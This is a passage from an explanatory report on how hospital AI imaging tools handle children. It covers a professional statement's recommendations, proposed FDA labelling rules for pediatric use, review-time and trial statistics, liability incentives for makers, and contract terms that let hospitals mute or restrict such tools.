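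A single rating would be easy to understand but too crude for many tools. The Korean chest X-ray software, for instance, would need one rating for babies and another for ten-year-olds. Results for each age group would be more useful.

The statement recommends that buyers choose tools validated on children and try them in a pilot or in shadow mode before wider use. Each hospital should set its own standard for acceptable accuracy, through a committee that includes clinicians and managers. Hospitals should also define when staff must not use a tool, record any harm it causes, and actively involve pediatric radiologists in these decisions. According to the statement, AI is not ready for use in investigations of child abuse. The statement cites a study in which children and young adults wanted human oversight and clear accountability when AI fails.

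This advice is sound for a large children's hospital but harder to follow in a small general hospital with no pediatric radiologist, where adult tools are also most likely to run on children unnoticed. The statement's summary recommendations do not include having software automatically block an adult tool when the patient is a child.

### Should every label mention children?

Zapotoczny and colleagues, who found few labels with a usable age limit, want the FDA to standardise how makers state ages and to adopt one definition of a child. Carey, in *Physicians prod U.S. FDA for pediatric AI regulatory carveout*, lists their other proposals. Makers of tools for "all ages" would have to report results in children or justify leaving them out. The FDA would agree in advance to certain updates, so that a company with little data on children could collect more after launch and then extend the label.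 Public money would help fund shared collections of children's data.

Hunter and colleagues support clearer labels in an editorial, but Craven (2026), in *Study*, reports their concern that makers would respond by writing "not indicated for pediatric use" on everything. This would deliberately exclude children, who had previously just been overlooked.

Explicitly excluding children from a tool's scope would be a real loss for those the tool could have helped. It would still be better for a hospital writing a scope rule than not mentioning children at all, because the hospital can enforce a clear exclusion, and it is obvious who is responsible if the tool is used on a child anyway.

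Makers also have reason to worry about the cost of labelling a device for children. These devices took a median of 162 days to get through FDA review, compared with 134 for others, and 14.3% had a registered clinical trial, compared with 2.2% of others. Hunter and colleagues suspect that reviewers expect stronger evidence for children even though the law doesn't require it. But only 42 devices in the comparison were labelled for children, so the 28-day difference could easily have other causes. The cost of finding enough patients is more certain, since even with 21 sites the brain-bleed study had only 172 scans with bleeds.

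The editorial suggests easier routes to approval, including smaller studies, data from everyday use, and incentives like those for rare-disease drugs. Smaller studies would give less certain results. If a tool found 27 of 30 children with a condition, its true sensitivity could be from about 74% to 97%. That uncertainty might be acceptable for software that only moves a scan up the queue, but not for software that decides whether a child needs surgery.

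Liability gives makers a further reason to leave children off a tool's label. A company whose label covers only adults can blame the hospital if the tool fails on a child, but it has to answer for the tool's performance on children once it adds them to the label. Hospitals can object that they are expected to judge whether a tool suits their patients without the test data, which the maker holds.

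Staff who fear blame will tend to leave a tool running. If a patient with a bleed waits too long while the software is off, anyone can see from the log who switched it off, whereas a bleed missed while the software is on looks like an ordinary limitation of the product. A policy agreed in advance reduces the pressure to leave it on, because a duty manager who mutes an alert is then carrying out the hospital's decision rather than a personal one.

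Hospitals can settle some of this through purchasing contracts without waiting for new laws. A contract could require the maker to state the minimum patient age and the number of test patients in each age group, and to give notice before any update that affects the age filter. It could also require a way for the hospital to mute the tool at any hour without calling the company.
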